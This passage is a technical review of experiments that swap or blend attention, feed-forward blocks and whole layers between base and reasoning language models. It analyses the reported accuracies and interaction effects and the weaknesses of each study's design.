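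The plain hybrid made ten attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, and 15 of the 300 attempts succeeded. Its 21.2% on GPQA Diamond is no better than guessing, since each question has four options. It solved 280 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The survey cited earlier lists the donor's score there as 92.8%, which would be 464 problems. The donor's answers also lengthened more between tests, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to about 13,000 on AIME 2025, while the hybrid's grew only from 999 to 1,677.

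Hu and colleagues show the parents' accuracies as bars in a chart, without printing the numbers. They report that the hybrid's accuracy and answer length are similar to the base model's, with moderate gains on some of the mathematics tests. Those gains are hard to interpret because they tested the base model with worked examples at temperature 0 and the hybrid without examples at temperature 0.7. Prompt format strongly affects the hybrid, which lost 24 points on MATH-500 when given the base model's prompts. The base model might also score differently without the examples, so the chart does not show how much the donor's attention contributed.

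Refitting the gains barely changed the average. The hybrid succeeded on five more AIME attempts but solved eleven fewer MATH-500 problems. Mismatched gains are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the hybrid's failure to reason.

The next-token comparison mentioned earlier shows partial progress that accuracy on whole problems can hide. The hybrid's predictions differed from the donor's at 28.5% of positions, compared with 39.2% for the base model, so the donor's attention, embeddings, gains and output head removed about a quarter of the disagreement. These components evidently carry something the donor learned, though not enough to start long reasoning. The researchers then retrained only the hybrid's feed-forward weights to match the donor's predictions, which reduced the disagreement to 8.5%.

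The 20 points measure what feed-forward training adds when the donor's attention is already in place. The same training might add more or less with the base model's attention, which Hu and colleagues did not test. These figures therefore do not establish that attention and the other weights account for 10.7 points of the gain and the feed-forward blocks for 20.

### Modeling the feed-forward change with sparse adapters

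To see what had changed inside the feed-forward blocks, Hu and colleagues trained what they call transcoder adapters. In each layer $l$, the base model's feed-forward block runs as before, and a small network $T_l$ reads the same input $x$ and adds a correction:

$$T_l(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{base}}_l(x)+T_l(x)\approx\mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{donor}}_l(x)$$

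Each of the 8,192 rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects one pattern in the input, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the vector that the adapter adds when the pattern appears. A row and its column form a feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature adds nothing when its pattern is absent. Attention and all other weights come from the donor, so the result is the 7B hybrid plus 28 adapters.

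The training text was 50,000 solutions, about 380 million tokens, written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Training penalized differences from the donor in the next-token probabilities and in the residual stream after each layer. Another penalty worked like a small swapping experiment. The researchers passed the stream from partway up one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalized the resulting change in the final predictions. Without this penalty, the streams still matched closely, but predictions worsened more when the researchers combined layers from the two models. A penalty on feature activity kept most features inactive at any given token.

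The corrections were very sparse. In the sparsest version, each layer used one feature about every ten tokens, or roughly three features per token across the whole network. Even this version reduced next-token disagreement from 28.5% to 13.6%. The densest version, with about ten active features per layer, reduced it to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% achieved by retraining all the feed-forward weights.

On the benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained in reasoning training, and answers became as long as the donor's. A version with 1.4 active features per layer succeeded in 26% of its AIME 2025 attempts, up from 5.0% for the plain hybrid. The densest adapters reduced derailment from 31.6% of answers to 3.3%. Retraining the full feed-forward weights left a similar gap to the donor, so Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, since the donor had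 learned from far more samples, generated by a different model.

The adapters show that a sparse change to the feed-forward computation is enough for reasoning when the donor's attention is present. However, they are new components trained on reasoning solutions, not restored donor weights, and partial fine-tuning has already shown that a model can learn to reason through changes to whichever modules are left trainable. A useful control would be to train the same adapters on a model with the base's attention. If they worked equally well, the donor's attention would be unnecessary. If they did much worse, the attention and feed-forward changes would depend on each other.

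Hu and colleagues also had a language model sort a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activates them. About 48% responded to ordinary elements of language such as punctuation, 37% to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% to behavior typical of reasoning models. They suggest that much of the training's effect may be added domain knowledge. But a count of features does not measure their influence, and a small group that produces words such as "wait" has a large effect on answer length, as discussed in a later section. The donor's training data also included much general material, so some features in the language group may be unrelated to reasoning.

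### Main effects and interaction

The 7B hybrid, the opposite hybrid and their two parents form a two-by-two experiment, with attention and the feed-forward blocks each taken from either parent. Let $y_{am}$ be a model's score, where $a$ is 1 if attention comes from the reasoning model and 0 if it comes from the base, and $m$ does the same for the feed-forward blocks. The base model's score is then $y_{00}$, the reasoning model's is $y_{11}$, and the two hybrids' are $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$.

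The main effect of a block type is the gain from switching it to the reasoning model's weights, averaged over both settings of the other type:

$$E_{\mathrm{attn}}=\tfrac12\left[(y_{10}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{01})\right]$$

$$E_{\mathrm{MLP}}=\tfrac12\left[(y_{01}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{10})\right]$$

The interaction measures how much the gain from one change depends on whether the other is present:

$$I=(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00})=y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}$$

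Suppose that the base model and both hybrids score 10 and the reasoning model scores 50. Swapping in only the reasoning model's attention or only its feed-forward blocks doesn't raise the score, so the 40-point gain requires both. The interaction is 40, but each swap also has a main effect of 20. Someone who looked only at the main effects would wrongly conclude that attention and the feed-forward blocks each contribute half of the gain independently.

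The available evidence fills only part of the table for the 7B distilled pair. The row labels include embeddings, gains and the output head, which came from the same parent as attention in both hybrids.

| | Base feed-forward blocks | Reasoning feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Base attention and other weights | the base model: short answers, accuracy similar to the hybrid below | large loss of performance, no scores published |
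| Reasoning attention and other weights | the hybrid: 56.0% on MATH-500, about 1,000 tokens | the reasoning model: 92.8% on MATH-500, about 4,000 tokens |

The upper right cell comes from Shao and Wu, whose feed-forward swap seriously damaged the 7B model and made the 1.5B model produce only repetitive text. The 92.8% figure comes from the survey rather than the laboratory that tested the hybrid. The table therefore mixes three sources with different prompts and token limits, and one cell contains only a verbal description.

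Even so, it is informative about the interaction. If the two sets of changes contributed independently, the feed-forward changes would add as much to the base model as they add to the hybrid, 36.8 points on MATH-500, and the upper right model would be nearly as good as the reasoning model. Shao and Wu found that it was worse than the base model. No plausible difference between laboratories is large enough to explain this gap, so the interaction is positive and large.

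There are two possible reasons why one hybrid hardly reasons and another breaks. The changes may work only together, for example if the new feed-forward blocks process information that only the new attention collects. Alternatively, the donor's feed-forward blocks may contain most of the ability but work poorly with the base model's attention. Either would produce these results, so we can't tell from the table which is correct.

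### The sweep in *GRIP*

The *GRIP* experiment described earlier avoided broken models by mixing the weights of the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B instead of swapping their blocks. It raised the Thinking model's share, $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for attention alone, for the feed-forward blocks alone, and for all weights together. In the first two sweeps, the remaining weights stayed an even mix of the two models.

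The accuracies are averages over AIME 2025, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, grade-school mathematics and programming problems. On these tests, the Instruct model averaged 0.583 with 3,153 tokens per answer, and the Thinking model averaged 0.760 with 10,856 tokens.

| Blocks varied | Range of average accuracy | Increase in answer length | Thinking share of all block weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.690 to 0.722 | 26% | 37% to 63% |
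| Feed-forward | 0.612 to 0.782 | 178% | 13% to 87% |

*GRIP* concludes that the feed-forward blocks drive most of the accuracy and length, while attention has little effect. The feed-forward sweep spans 17.0 points, almost as much as the 17.7-point gap between the parents. It peaked at 0.782 with $\alpha$ at 0.9, above both the Thinking model and the best uniform mixture of all weights, which reached 0.760. *The Thinking Spectrum* also reports many mixtures of this kind that are more accurate and more concise than the thinking model.

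The last column of the table quantifies the size advantage mentioned earlier. According to its public configuration, Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, a residual stream of 2,560 numbers and a feed-forward width of 9,728. Each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. The feed-forward blocks therefore have 2.69 billion weights and attention has 0.94 billion, so the feed-forward share is 74%. With everything else fixed at one half, the attention sweep raises the Thinking model's share of the block weights only from 37% to 63%, while the feed-forward sweep raises it from 13% to 87%.

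This difference alone could produce a result not far from the one observed, even if the location of the Thinking weights did not matter. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) mixed all the weights of the same two models and sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem. Raising the Thinking share from 40% to 60% increased accuracy from 55.8% to 71.0% on AIME 2025 and from 61.3% to 66.2% on GPQA Diamond. Those two gains alone would raise a five-test average by 4 points. The attention sweep covers a slightly wider range of shares, and its accuracies span 3.2 points.

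This does not make the blocks equivalent. *GRIP* gives the range of the attention results but not their order, so accuracy may not have risen with $\alpha$, which would contradict the simple model. Wu and colleagues also varied the module types separately and concluded that the Thinking model's feed-forward modules are the main drivers of long reasoning. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025) provides related evidence from a model that also processes images, where the method for transferring mathematical reasoning chose mostly feed-forward weights to merge. But none of these comparisons controls for the larger size of the feed-forward blocks. A fairer comparison in Qwen3-4B would move about 3,413 of the 9,728 feed-forward neurons in every layer, which would match the number of parameters moved in a full attention swap.

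#### Noise and the half-and-half setting

Every AIME score in *GRIP* corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which is consistent with a single run per model. *GRIP* reports 36.7% for the Instruct model on AIME 2025, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 46.6% over 64 samples. If AIME scores vary from run to run by about 5 points, as they did for the distilled 1.5B model, that alone gives the five-test average a standard deviation of 1 point. Eleven runs of one unchanged model would then typically span about 3 points, as much as the whole attention sweep, so the data are compatible with a small effect of attention or none.

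At $\alpha=0.5$, all three sweeps test the same model, because every weight is at the even blend. *GRIP* nevertheless reports that the feed-forward sweep beat the sweep of all weights at every $\alpha$ from 0.4 up. Either the difference at 0.5 is noise or the statement is slightly imprecise.

Holding the other blocks at an even blend also complicates *GRIP*'s single-block sweeps. Wu and colleagues found that a mixture of these two models marked off an explicit thinking section in 1.4% of its AIME answers when the Thinking model's share was 40%, in 59.6% at 50%, and in 100% at 60%. Each sweep therefore starts from a model that is close to switching between two styles of answering. A change that pushes it toward one style may look much more important than it would in either parent.

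Both parents are trained models that can already reason. Without any marked thinking section, the Instruct model averaged 15,097 tokens per AIME answer in Wu and colleagues' tests and solved nearly half the problems. By their measure of weight distance, the Instruct and Thinking models are also less than half as far from each other as either is from the pretrained base. The sweep therefore compares two related models and shows what makes one of them reason longer and better. The distilled 7B pair poses a different problem because its base model rarely reasons at length.

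#### Why the sweep cannot show an interaction

The main limitation for present purposes is that *GRIP* never combines pure Thinking attention with pure Instruct feed-forward blocks, or the reverse. Suppose that accuracy depends on the two shares in the simplest way that allows an interaction:

$$y(a,m)=y_{00}+Aa+Mm+Iam$$

Here $a$ and $m$ can take any value from 0 to 1, $A$ is the gain from Thinking attention in the Instruct model, and $M$ is the gain from Thinking feed-forward blocks. Sweeping $a$ from 0 to 1 with $m$ fixed at one half changes accuracy by $A+I/2$, and sweeping $m$ with $a$ fixed at one half changes it by $M+I/2$. These changes equal the main effects, and they sum to $A+M+I$, the full gap between the parents, whatever the value of $I$.

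A flat attention sweep could therefore mean that attention has no effect in either setting, or that it lowers accuracy with Instruct feed-forward blocks and raises it by the same amount with Thinking ones. Wu and colleagues found an abrupt change in style, so real accuracy does not follow this formula closely, which makes it even less safe to infer accuracy at the corners from accuracy in the middle.

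*GRIP*'s training results also suggest that attention matters in at least some layers. The method learns a separate $\alpha$ for each block, with rewards for correct, short answers. The coefficients all start at 0.8 and spread during training to a standard deviation of about 0.30 across layers, for both attention and feed-forward blocks. It may help to move some attention layers toward Thinking and others toward Instruct, and a sweep that moves them all together would average these effects out. However, coefficients with little influence can also drift during training, so the spread alone does not prove that attention matters.

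A coarser version of the method, with one $\alpha$ per layer for both attention and feed-forward blocks, averaged 73.5%, compared with 76.5% for separate coefficients. The coarser version was scored at training step 230 and the other at step 750, so the gap is not good evidence that the two kinds of block need different mixtures.

### Two experiments with all four cells

The rank-1 adapters of Ward and colleagues, described earlier, provide a complete table of scores for one 32B model under one test setup. Applied to these scores, the formulas above give the following effects, in percentage points:

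| Test | Attention main effect | Feed-forward main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

On MATH-500, the effects of the attention and feed-forward adapters are additive. On the much harder AIME, their interaction is almost as large as the feed-forward effect. The model solved three fewer problems when the attention adapters were added alone, but four more when they were added to a model that already had the feed-forward adapters. These changes average to a main effect near zero, and such cancellation could explain a flat attention sweep.

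The AIME figure is uncertain because an interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single score. With a standard deviation of 5 points per run, the interaction's is about 10, and 23.3 is a little more than twice that. Joint training may also have made each set of adapters depend on the other. But the adapters are so small that removing half of them is unlikely to break the model the way a full feed-forward swap does, so their interaction is better evidence of cooperation than the one in the 7B table.

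Two independent improvements can produce an interaction on long solutions, so cooperation between attention and the feed-forward blocks need not mean that they carry out a joint computation. Suppose that a model makes a fatal error in 4% of steps, and that each of two changes halves this rate. The interaction is then −6.5 points on a 10-step problem and +11.8 points on a 100-step problem, although the changes act independently in both. An interaction that appears only on the harder test could therefore come from the length of its solutions. Measuring errors per step, or comparing next-token predictions on fixed text, would reduce this problem.

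*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports results for all four combinations of intact and damaged attention and feed-forward blocks in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Damage here means removing the weaker components of selected weight matrices, and scores are averaged over five reasoning tasks. Damaging attention lowered the average score by 23.1 points, damaging the feed-forward blocks lowered it by 15.3, and damaging both lowered it by 27.4. If intact blocks are the "on" setting, the main effects are 17.6 points for attention and 9.8 for the feed-forward blocks, with an interaction of 11.0. Equal damage to random matrices lowered the score by only 2.0 points.

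Attention matters more here, the reverse of the adapter result. The two experiments remove different things: the damage affects weights learned throughout the model's training, whereas the adapters contain only what reasoning training added. The amounts removed from attention and the feed-forward blocks also differed. Part of the interaction may be a floor effect, since a model that has already lost most of its reasoning has less to lose from further damage.

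### Completing the table

For the 7B distilled pair, the hybrid with the base model's attention and the reasoning model's feed-forward blocks still needs to be tested under the same conditions as the hybrid that Hu and colleagues built. The base model also needs testing with the same prompts and temperature. On AIME, running each of the four models ten times would reduce the standard deviation of the interaction from about 10 points to 3.

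Embeddings, gains and the output head should form a separate group, because any of them may account for the effects attributed to attention in the tables above. This group, the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks can each come from either parent, which gives eight models, including the two parents. Swapping the embeddings is straightforward at 7B, where both parents have separate input and output matrices.

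Running this exchange on the Qwen3-4B pair would require only two more models, one combining Thinking attention with Instruct feed-forward blocks and one doing the reverse. Since these parents can be mixed without breaking down, full swaps between them are less likely to produce the nonsense that makes the 1.5B result hard to interpret.

If the hybrid with reasoning feed-forward blocks still breaks, training can help show why. An experimenter could apply Hu and colleagues' adapters to the feed-forward blocks while keeping the base model's attention, and in a second version to attention while keeping the base model's feed-forward blocks. For a fair comparison, both versions would need the same number of trainable weights and the same training text. If only one version succeeded, that would be evidence that changes to the component it trained matter more. If both succeeded, the untrained hybrids'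 low scores would reflect how well the weights fit together more than where the ability lies.

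## Swapping layers by depth

Researchers can also divide a model by depth. Instead of taking one type of module from every layer, they copy whole layers from part of the network, including the attention blocks, feed-forward blocks, biases and normalization gains. If $f_l$ is the computation of layer $l$ in a network of $L$ layers, a hybrid with layers $a$ to $b$ from the donor $D$ and the rest from the recipient $R$ computes

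$$f^R_{L-1}\circ\cdots\circ f^R_{b+1}\circ f^D_b\circ\cdots\circ f^D_a\circ f^R_{a-1}\circ\cdots\circ f^R_0$$

where the rightmost function runs first.

This kind of swap avoids several of the mismatches described earlier because it keeps value and output projections together, and keeps gains with the projections that follow them. It joins the two models only at the bottom and top of the copied block, whereas an o_proj swap joins them in every layer. All layers of a model are also the same size, so an experimenter can move a block of fixed width up and down the network without changing the number of donor weights. A 28-layer model has only 406 contiguous blocks to choose from. However, the swap can't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward computation inside the block.

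### Exchanging thirds of a network

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) swapped thirds of the language layers in vision-language models, which answer questions about images as well as text. They used three public model families, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, each with a checkpoint from after supervised training and a later one from after reinforcement learning. All three families build on a Qwen model with 28 language layers. The early third is layers 0 to 9, the middle third is layers 10 to 18, and the late third is layers 19 to 27.

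Li and colleagues tested all eight models that can be made by taking each third from either checkpoint, including the two parents. They measured text reasoning on MATH-500. To measure how well a model links vision to reasoning, they used mathematical questions about images. An answer counted only if the model was right both when it saw the image and when it saw a black image with a written description of the original. In the table, three letters show the sources of a model's early, middle and late thirds, with S for the supervised checkpoint and R for its reinforcement-learning successor.

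| Source of each third | Text reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 | Linking vision to reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S S S (supervised parent) | 78 | 60 | 81 | 55 | 46 | 56 |
| S R R | 81 | 61 | 85 | 59 | 51 | 59 |
| R S S | 73 | 79 | 85 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| R R S | 78 | 64 | 84 | 63 | 50 | 58 |
| S S R | 73 | 64 | 84 | 58 | 50 | 58 |
| S R S | 80 | 56 | 86 | 58 | 52 | 60 |
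| R S R | 73 | 72 | 88 | 55 | 57 | 51 |
| R R R (reinforcement-learning parent) | 78 | 62 | 88 | 61 | 54 | 59 |

Li and colleagues emphasize the second row, where the middle and late thirds come from the reinforcement-learning model. Text reasoning scores rise by 3, 1 and 4 points, and scores for linking vision to reasoning rise by 4, 5 and 3. They conclude that reinforcement learning improves the middle and late layers in ways that transfer.

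The other rows weaken this conclusion. In MMR1, the early third alone raises text reasoning by 19 points, to 79%, but the donor scores only 62%, so the extra points can't be an ability that the donor shows on this test. In ReVisual-R1, the early third alone gains 4 points, as much as the other two thirds together. The early and middle thirds together do about as well as the favored combination, with gains of 0, 4 and 3 points in text reasoning and 8, 4 and 2 in linking vision to reasoning.

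Reinforcement learning also did little for text reasoning in two of the families. The OpenMMReasoner parents both score 78%, and the MMR1 parents differ by 2 points. The ReVisual-R1 parents differ by 7 points, so that is the only family with much improvement to trace to particular layers.

Because all eight combinations exist, the main effect of each third can be computed as before, by averaging over every setting of the other two. The effects are in percentage points.

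| Third taken from the reinforcement-learning model | Text reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 | Linking vision to reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2.5 | +9.0 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +4.5 | −2.3 |
| Middle | +5.0 | −8.0 | +1.3 | +4.0 | −0.5 | +3.8 |
| Late | −1.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −0.8 |

No third of the layers helps text reasoning in all three model families. The middle third helps link vision to reasoning in two of them, which gives some support to half of the claim. The last third has little effect on either ability.

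Most of these differences could be due to chance. Every score is a whole number, so the scores were probably rounded or each test used about 100 problems. With 100 problems, the difference between two models that each solve about 80% has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Even with all 500 problems, it would be about 2.5 points. The 19-point gain in MMR1 is too large to dismiss as chance, and it fits the conclusion least well of all the results.

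### Freezing one third during training

To test whether the changes to the middle and late layers are necessary, Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen. Their results do not support their claim that freezing the late third eliminated the improvements.

| Model | Text reasoning | Linking vision to reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
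|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 26 | 21 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| Full reinforcement learning | 34 | 29 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early third frozen | 36 | 31 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late third frozen | 34 | 27 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

With the late layers frozen, text reasoning still rose from 26% to 34%, the same as in full training. The score for linking vision to reasoning rose by 6 points, compared with 8 in full training. Text reasoning was highest when the middle third was frozen, although the claim also treats those layers as necessary. On the three visual mathematics benchmarks, the starting model averaged 34.0%, compared with 33.3% after full training and 33.2% after training with the late layers frozen. Full training therefore produced no average improvement on these benchmarks that freezing the late layers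 could have eliminated.

So the gain in text reasoning does not require changes to the late layers. It might still require changes to at least one of the middle and late groups, since training may rely on one when the other is frozen. No run tested this by freezing both at once.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The full-training row appears to be the published model, whereas the frozen runs used small batches and answers of at most 2,048 tokens. The supervised model in the first row scored 26% on text reasoning here but 78% in the swapping experiment, so the two experiments must have tested it under different conditions.

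The swaps test necessity more directly, in models that have already finished training. R R S is the reinforcement-learning model with its late third restored to the supervised weights. Compared with the intact model, it scores the same on text reasoning in OpenMMReasoner, 2 points higher in MMR1 and 4 points lower in ReVisual-R1. Like the freezing result, this suggests that the late layers play at most a modest role.

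Li and colleagues had reason to expect more from the late layers. When they skipped single layers of the original Qwen model, skipping late ones damaged mathematics most. But they limited answers to 128 new tokens, too few for most written solutions. Reinforcement learning also increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens, mainly in the middle and late layers. This shows where the models behave differently, but a change in earlier layers could be the cause.

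### Choosing a region before swapping it

Dividing a model into fixed thirds may split up the layers that matter. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead chose a block of layers by comparing the internal activity of a base model and its reasoning model. The method comes from neuroscientists, who use it to arrange brain regions by their patterns of connection.

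They ran both models on MATH-87, a subset of 87 MATH-500 problems, and recorded activity at 11 points in every layer. Within each model, they compared every pair of recording points using centered kernel alignment, a score that is high when two points treat the same tokens as similar. They then reduced the resulting table to one main coordinate per recording point, so that points with similar patterns of similarity received similar coordinates. After rotating the two models' coordinates into alignment, they averaged them within each layer and measured the displacement

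$$|\Delta_l|=\left|g_l^{\mathrm{reasoning}}-g_l^{\mathrm{base}}\right|$$

where $g_l$ is the average coordinate of layer $l$. The region is the longest unbroken run of layers in which the smoothed displacement is at least 70% of its peak. It must also cover at least 15% of the layers. Displacement had almost no relation to how far a layer's weights had moved, with a median rank correlation of −0.014, so the method doesn't simply pick the most heavily trained layers.

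Lee and colleagues applied this to six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set has a base model, a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model served as the recipient because it follows test instructions more reliably than a base model. Copying a block into it from the reasoning model therefore brings in reasoning training but also removes instruction tuning from the same layers.

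Copying the region without further training raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero on all three tests, but they reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same problems. The researchers had used MATH-87 to choose the regions, so they also tested once on the other 413 MATH-500 problems.

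| Model set | Layers copied | Recipient | With donor's region | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

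Five of the six recipients improved, though no single gain is large enough to rule out chance. Copying the region from the Qwen 7B donor, the distilled model used as the running example, closed 21% of the gap. The Qwen 14B and Llama 8B regions closed 17% and 10%. The region makes up 15% to 25% of the layers in these three sets, so it closed a share of the gap similar to or smaller than its share of the network. Copying it is enough for a modest improvement, but most of what the donors can do also depends on the other layers.

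### Moving the block through the network

Lee and colleagues tested whether position matters by keeping the width of the copied block fixed in each model and moving its starting layer by two at a time. This gave 85 positions across the six sets, including a few comparison blocks. They grouped the positions by how much of the region each block covered. The next table shows the average number of problems gained minus the number lost, calculated from their results for each model.

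| Share of the region covered | MATH-87, of 87 | AIME 2024, of 30 | AIME 2025, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.0 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Less than half | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Half or more | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| All | +2.8 | +1.6 | +2.0 |

The benefit grows steadily with overlap on all three tests. When the region was copied, the recipients still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for blocks outside the region. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%. Because every swap breaks some answers and repairs others, the net change can be positive for one block and negative for another of the same width.

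The region beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, although the confidence interval excluded zero in only eight. That average is easy to beat because it includes the first and last layers, where swaps are especially harmful. Choosing the layers whose weights had changed most is a weak alternative for the same reason, since in four of the six models this selected a block at or next to the bottom of the network.

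A block in the exact middle of the network is a fairer comparison. In Ministral 14B, that block is the same as the region. Across the other 15 comparisons, the region did better in 13, tied in one and did worse in one, averaging 6.8 points higher. The method therefore does more than avoid the ends of the network, at least in these six sets.

### Controls for length, inputs and selection rules

Copying the region lengthened answers, so the gain could have come from writing more. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait" to make the unmodified recipients continue, as Shao and Wu did. On AIME 2024, Ministral 3B scored 25.8% normally, at most 29.2% with forced continuation, and 38.3% with the donor's region. Qwen 14B scored 13.6% normally, at most 11.1% with forced continuation, and 22.2% with the region. On MATH-87, forced continuation did slightly better than the region in the two larger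 Ministral models. Forced continuation could not be used as a control for Qwen 7B, which wrote unrelated text when made to continue. Length alone explains little of the AIME gains, but it may account for some of the gains on easier problems.

The choice of problems used to find the region matters more than one would expect if reasoning always depended on the same layers. In a separate comparison, regions chosen using MATH-87 beat the average of three random blocks in five of six models, while regions chosen using AIME 2025 did so in only one, even when tested on AIME 2025. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method works better with problems the models can solve. Blocks chosen using Wikipedia text or random words usually helped less than the region chosen using math problems. However, Ministral 14B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 with a Wikipedia block that did not overlap the math region, compared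 with 47.5% with the math region.

The selected region also depends on the threshold and the reference model. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% moves the Qwen 7B region from layers 12–18 to layers 4–7. For Llama 8B, the standard threshold selected nearly half the network, so the researchers raised it to 85%. Measuring displacement from the instruction-tuned model, which is the actual recipient, gives completely different regions in all three Ministral sets. Blocks near those alternative regions did worse than the original ones in all nine comparisons, which supports the original choice of reference but doesn't explain it.

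To check general language ability, Lee and colleagues measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia passages and answered factual questions. Prediction improved in some models and worsened in others. Changes in accuracy on the questions ranged from −5.0 to +2.8 points. So swapping a block of layers can change mathematical performance without destroying fluency, although this doesn't show that fluency depends on the layers outside the block.

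### A base model as the recipient

Lee and colleagues also copied layers into a true base model, OLMo 3 7B. Its developers published checkpoints from successive stages of its supervised reasoning training. The base model solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems in MATH-87. The next table gives the number it solved after the researchers copied in seven layers from an intermediate checkpoint or the final one.

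| Layers copied | Donor after 8,000 steps | Donor at end of supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 27.3 | 22.3 |
| 4–10 | 35.3 | 36.7 |
| 8–14 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| 12–18 | 41.3 | 42.7 |
| 16–22 | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| 20–26 | 41.7 | 40.3 |
| 22–28 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| 24–30 | 42.3 | 12.3 |

The researchers had tracked layers 8–14 as the reasoning region in this model, but swapping in layers 22–28 from the final donor worked better. Ten of the 13 positions they tested with that donor improved on the base model, and those ten covered layers 4 to 28. A single reasoning region would not produce this pattern. Some of the gain may also come from more responses finishing properly, because the researchers marked any response that became repetitive or reached the token limit as wrong.

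The last row shows that copied layers can stop working well with the rest of the model as the donor trains further. Copying layers 24–30 from a donor in the middle of training helped, but with the same layers from the final donor, the model solved only 12.3 problems. The donor hadn't become worse at mathematics, since its own AIME scores rose by 13 to 18 points between 12,000 steps and the end of training. Its late layers had probably come to depend more on changes in the layers below them.

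Replacing the base model's layers 8–14 with those from any stage raised its accuracy on AIME by about 2 to 8 points. The base model was correct in fewer than 8% of its attempts, while the fully trained model scored 71% on AIME 2024 and 58% on AIME 2025. The token limits differed, but no reasonable correction for that would make these seven layers account for most of the gap.

Lee and colleagues report the reverse swap for a different ability. UltraMedical is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on medicine. Copying its layers 13–18 into its parent raised accuracy on medical examination questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, which closed 66% of the gap to UltraMedical's 73.0%. Restoring the parent's layers 13–18 in UltraMedical did not lower accuracy, which rose slightly to 73.8%. The block is therefore sufficient for much of the medical gain but not necessary, because the changes in other layers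 are sufficient too. The same reverse swap in the six reasoning models would show whether their regions are necessary or only one of several places from which some of the ability can be copied.

### Language and mathematics from different layers

If fluency and reasoning depend on different layers, we should be able to take each from a different model. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried this with two sets of models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. One set, the mathematics experts, was trained on English word problems. The other set, the language experts, was trained on general instructions and translations in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, without any mathematics.

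The hybrid takes its first few layers, and in some versions its last one or two, from a language expert, and its middle layers from a mathematics expert. The embeddings and output layers are averages of the two experts' layers. Some versions also average the layers at each boundary, but this did not reliably help. Bandarkar and colleagues paired three experts of each kind, making nine hybrids per language, and tested them on grade-school mathematics problems in that language. The scores are average percentages.

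| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language expert | Mathematics expert | All weights averaged | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

In Swahili and Telugu, the hybrid beat both parents. Its Swahili average was close to the 32.1% average of models trained on the two datasets together. In Bengali and Japanese, the standard hybrid did worse than the mathematics expert alone. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the method helps most in languages where the original model is weak, though four languages are too few to establish this.

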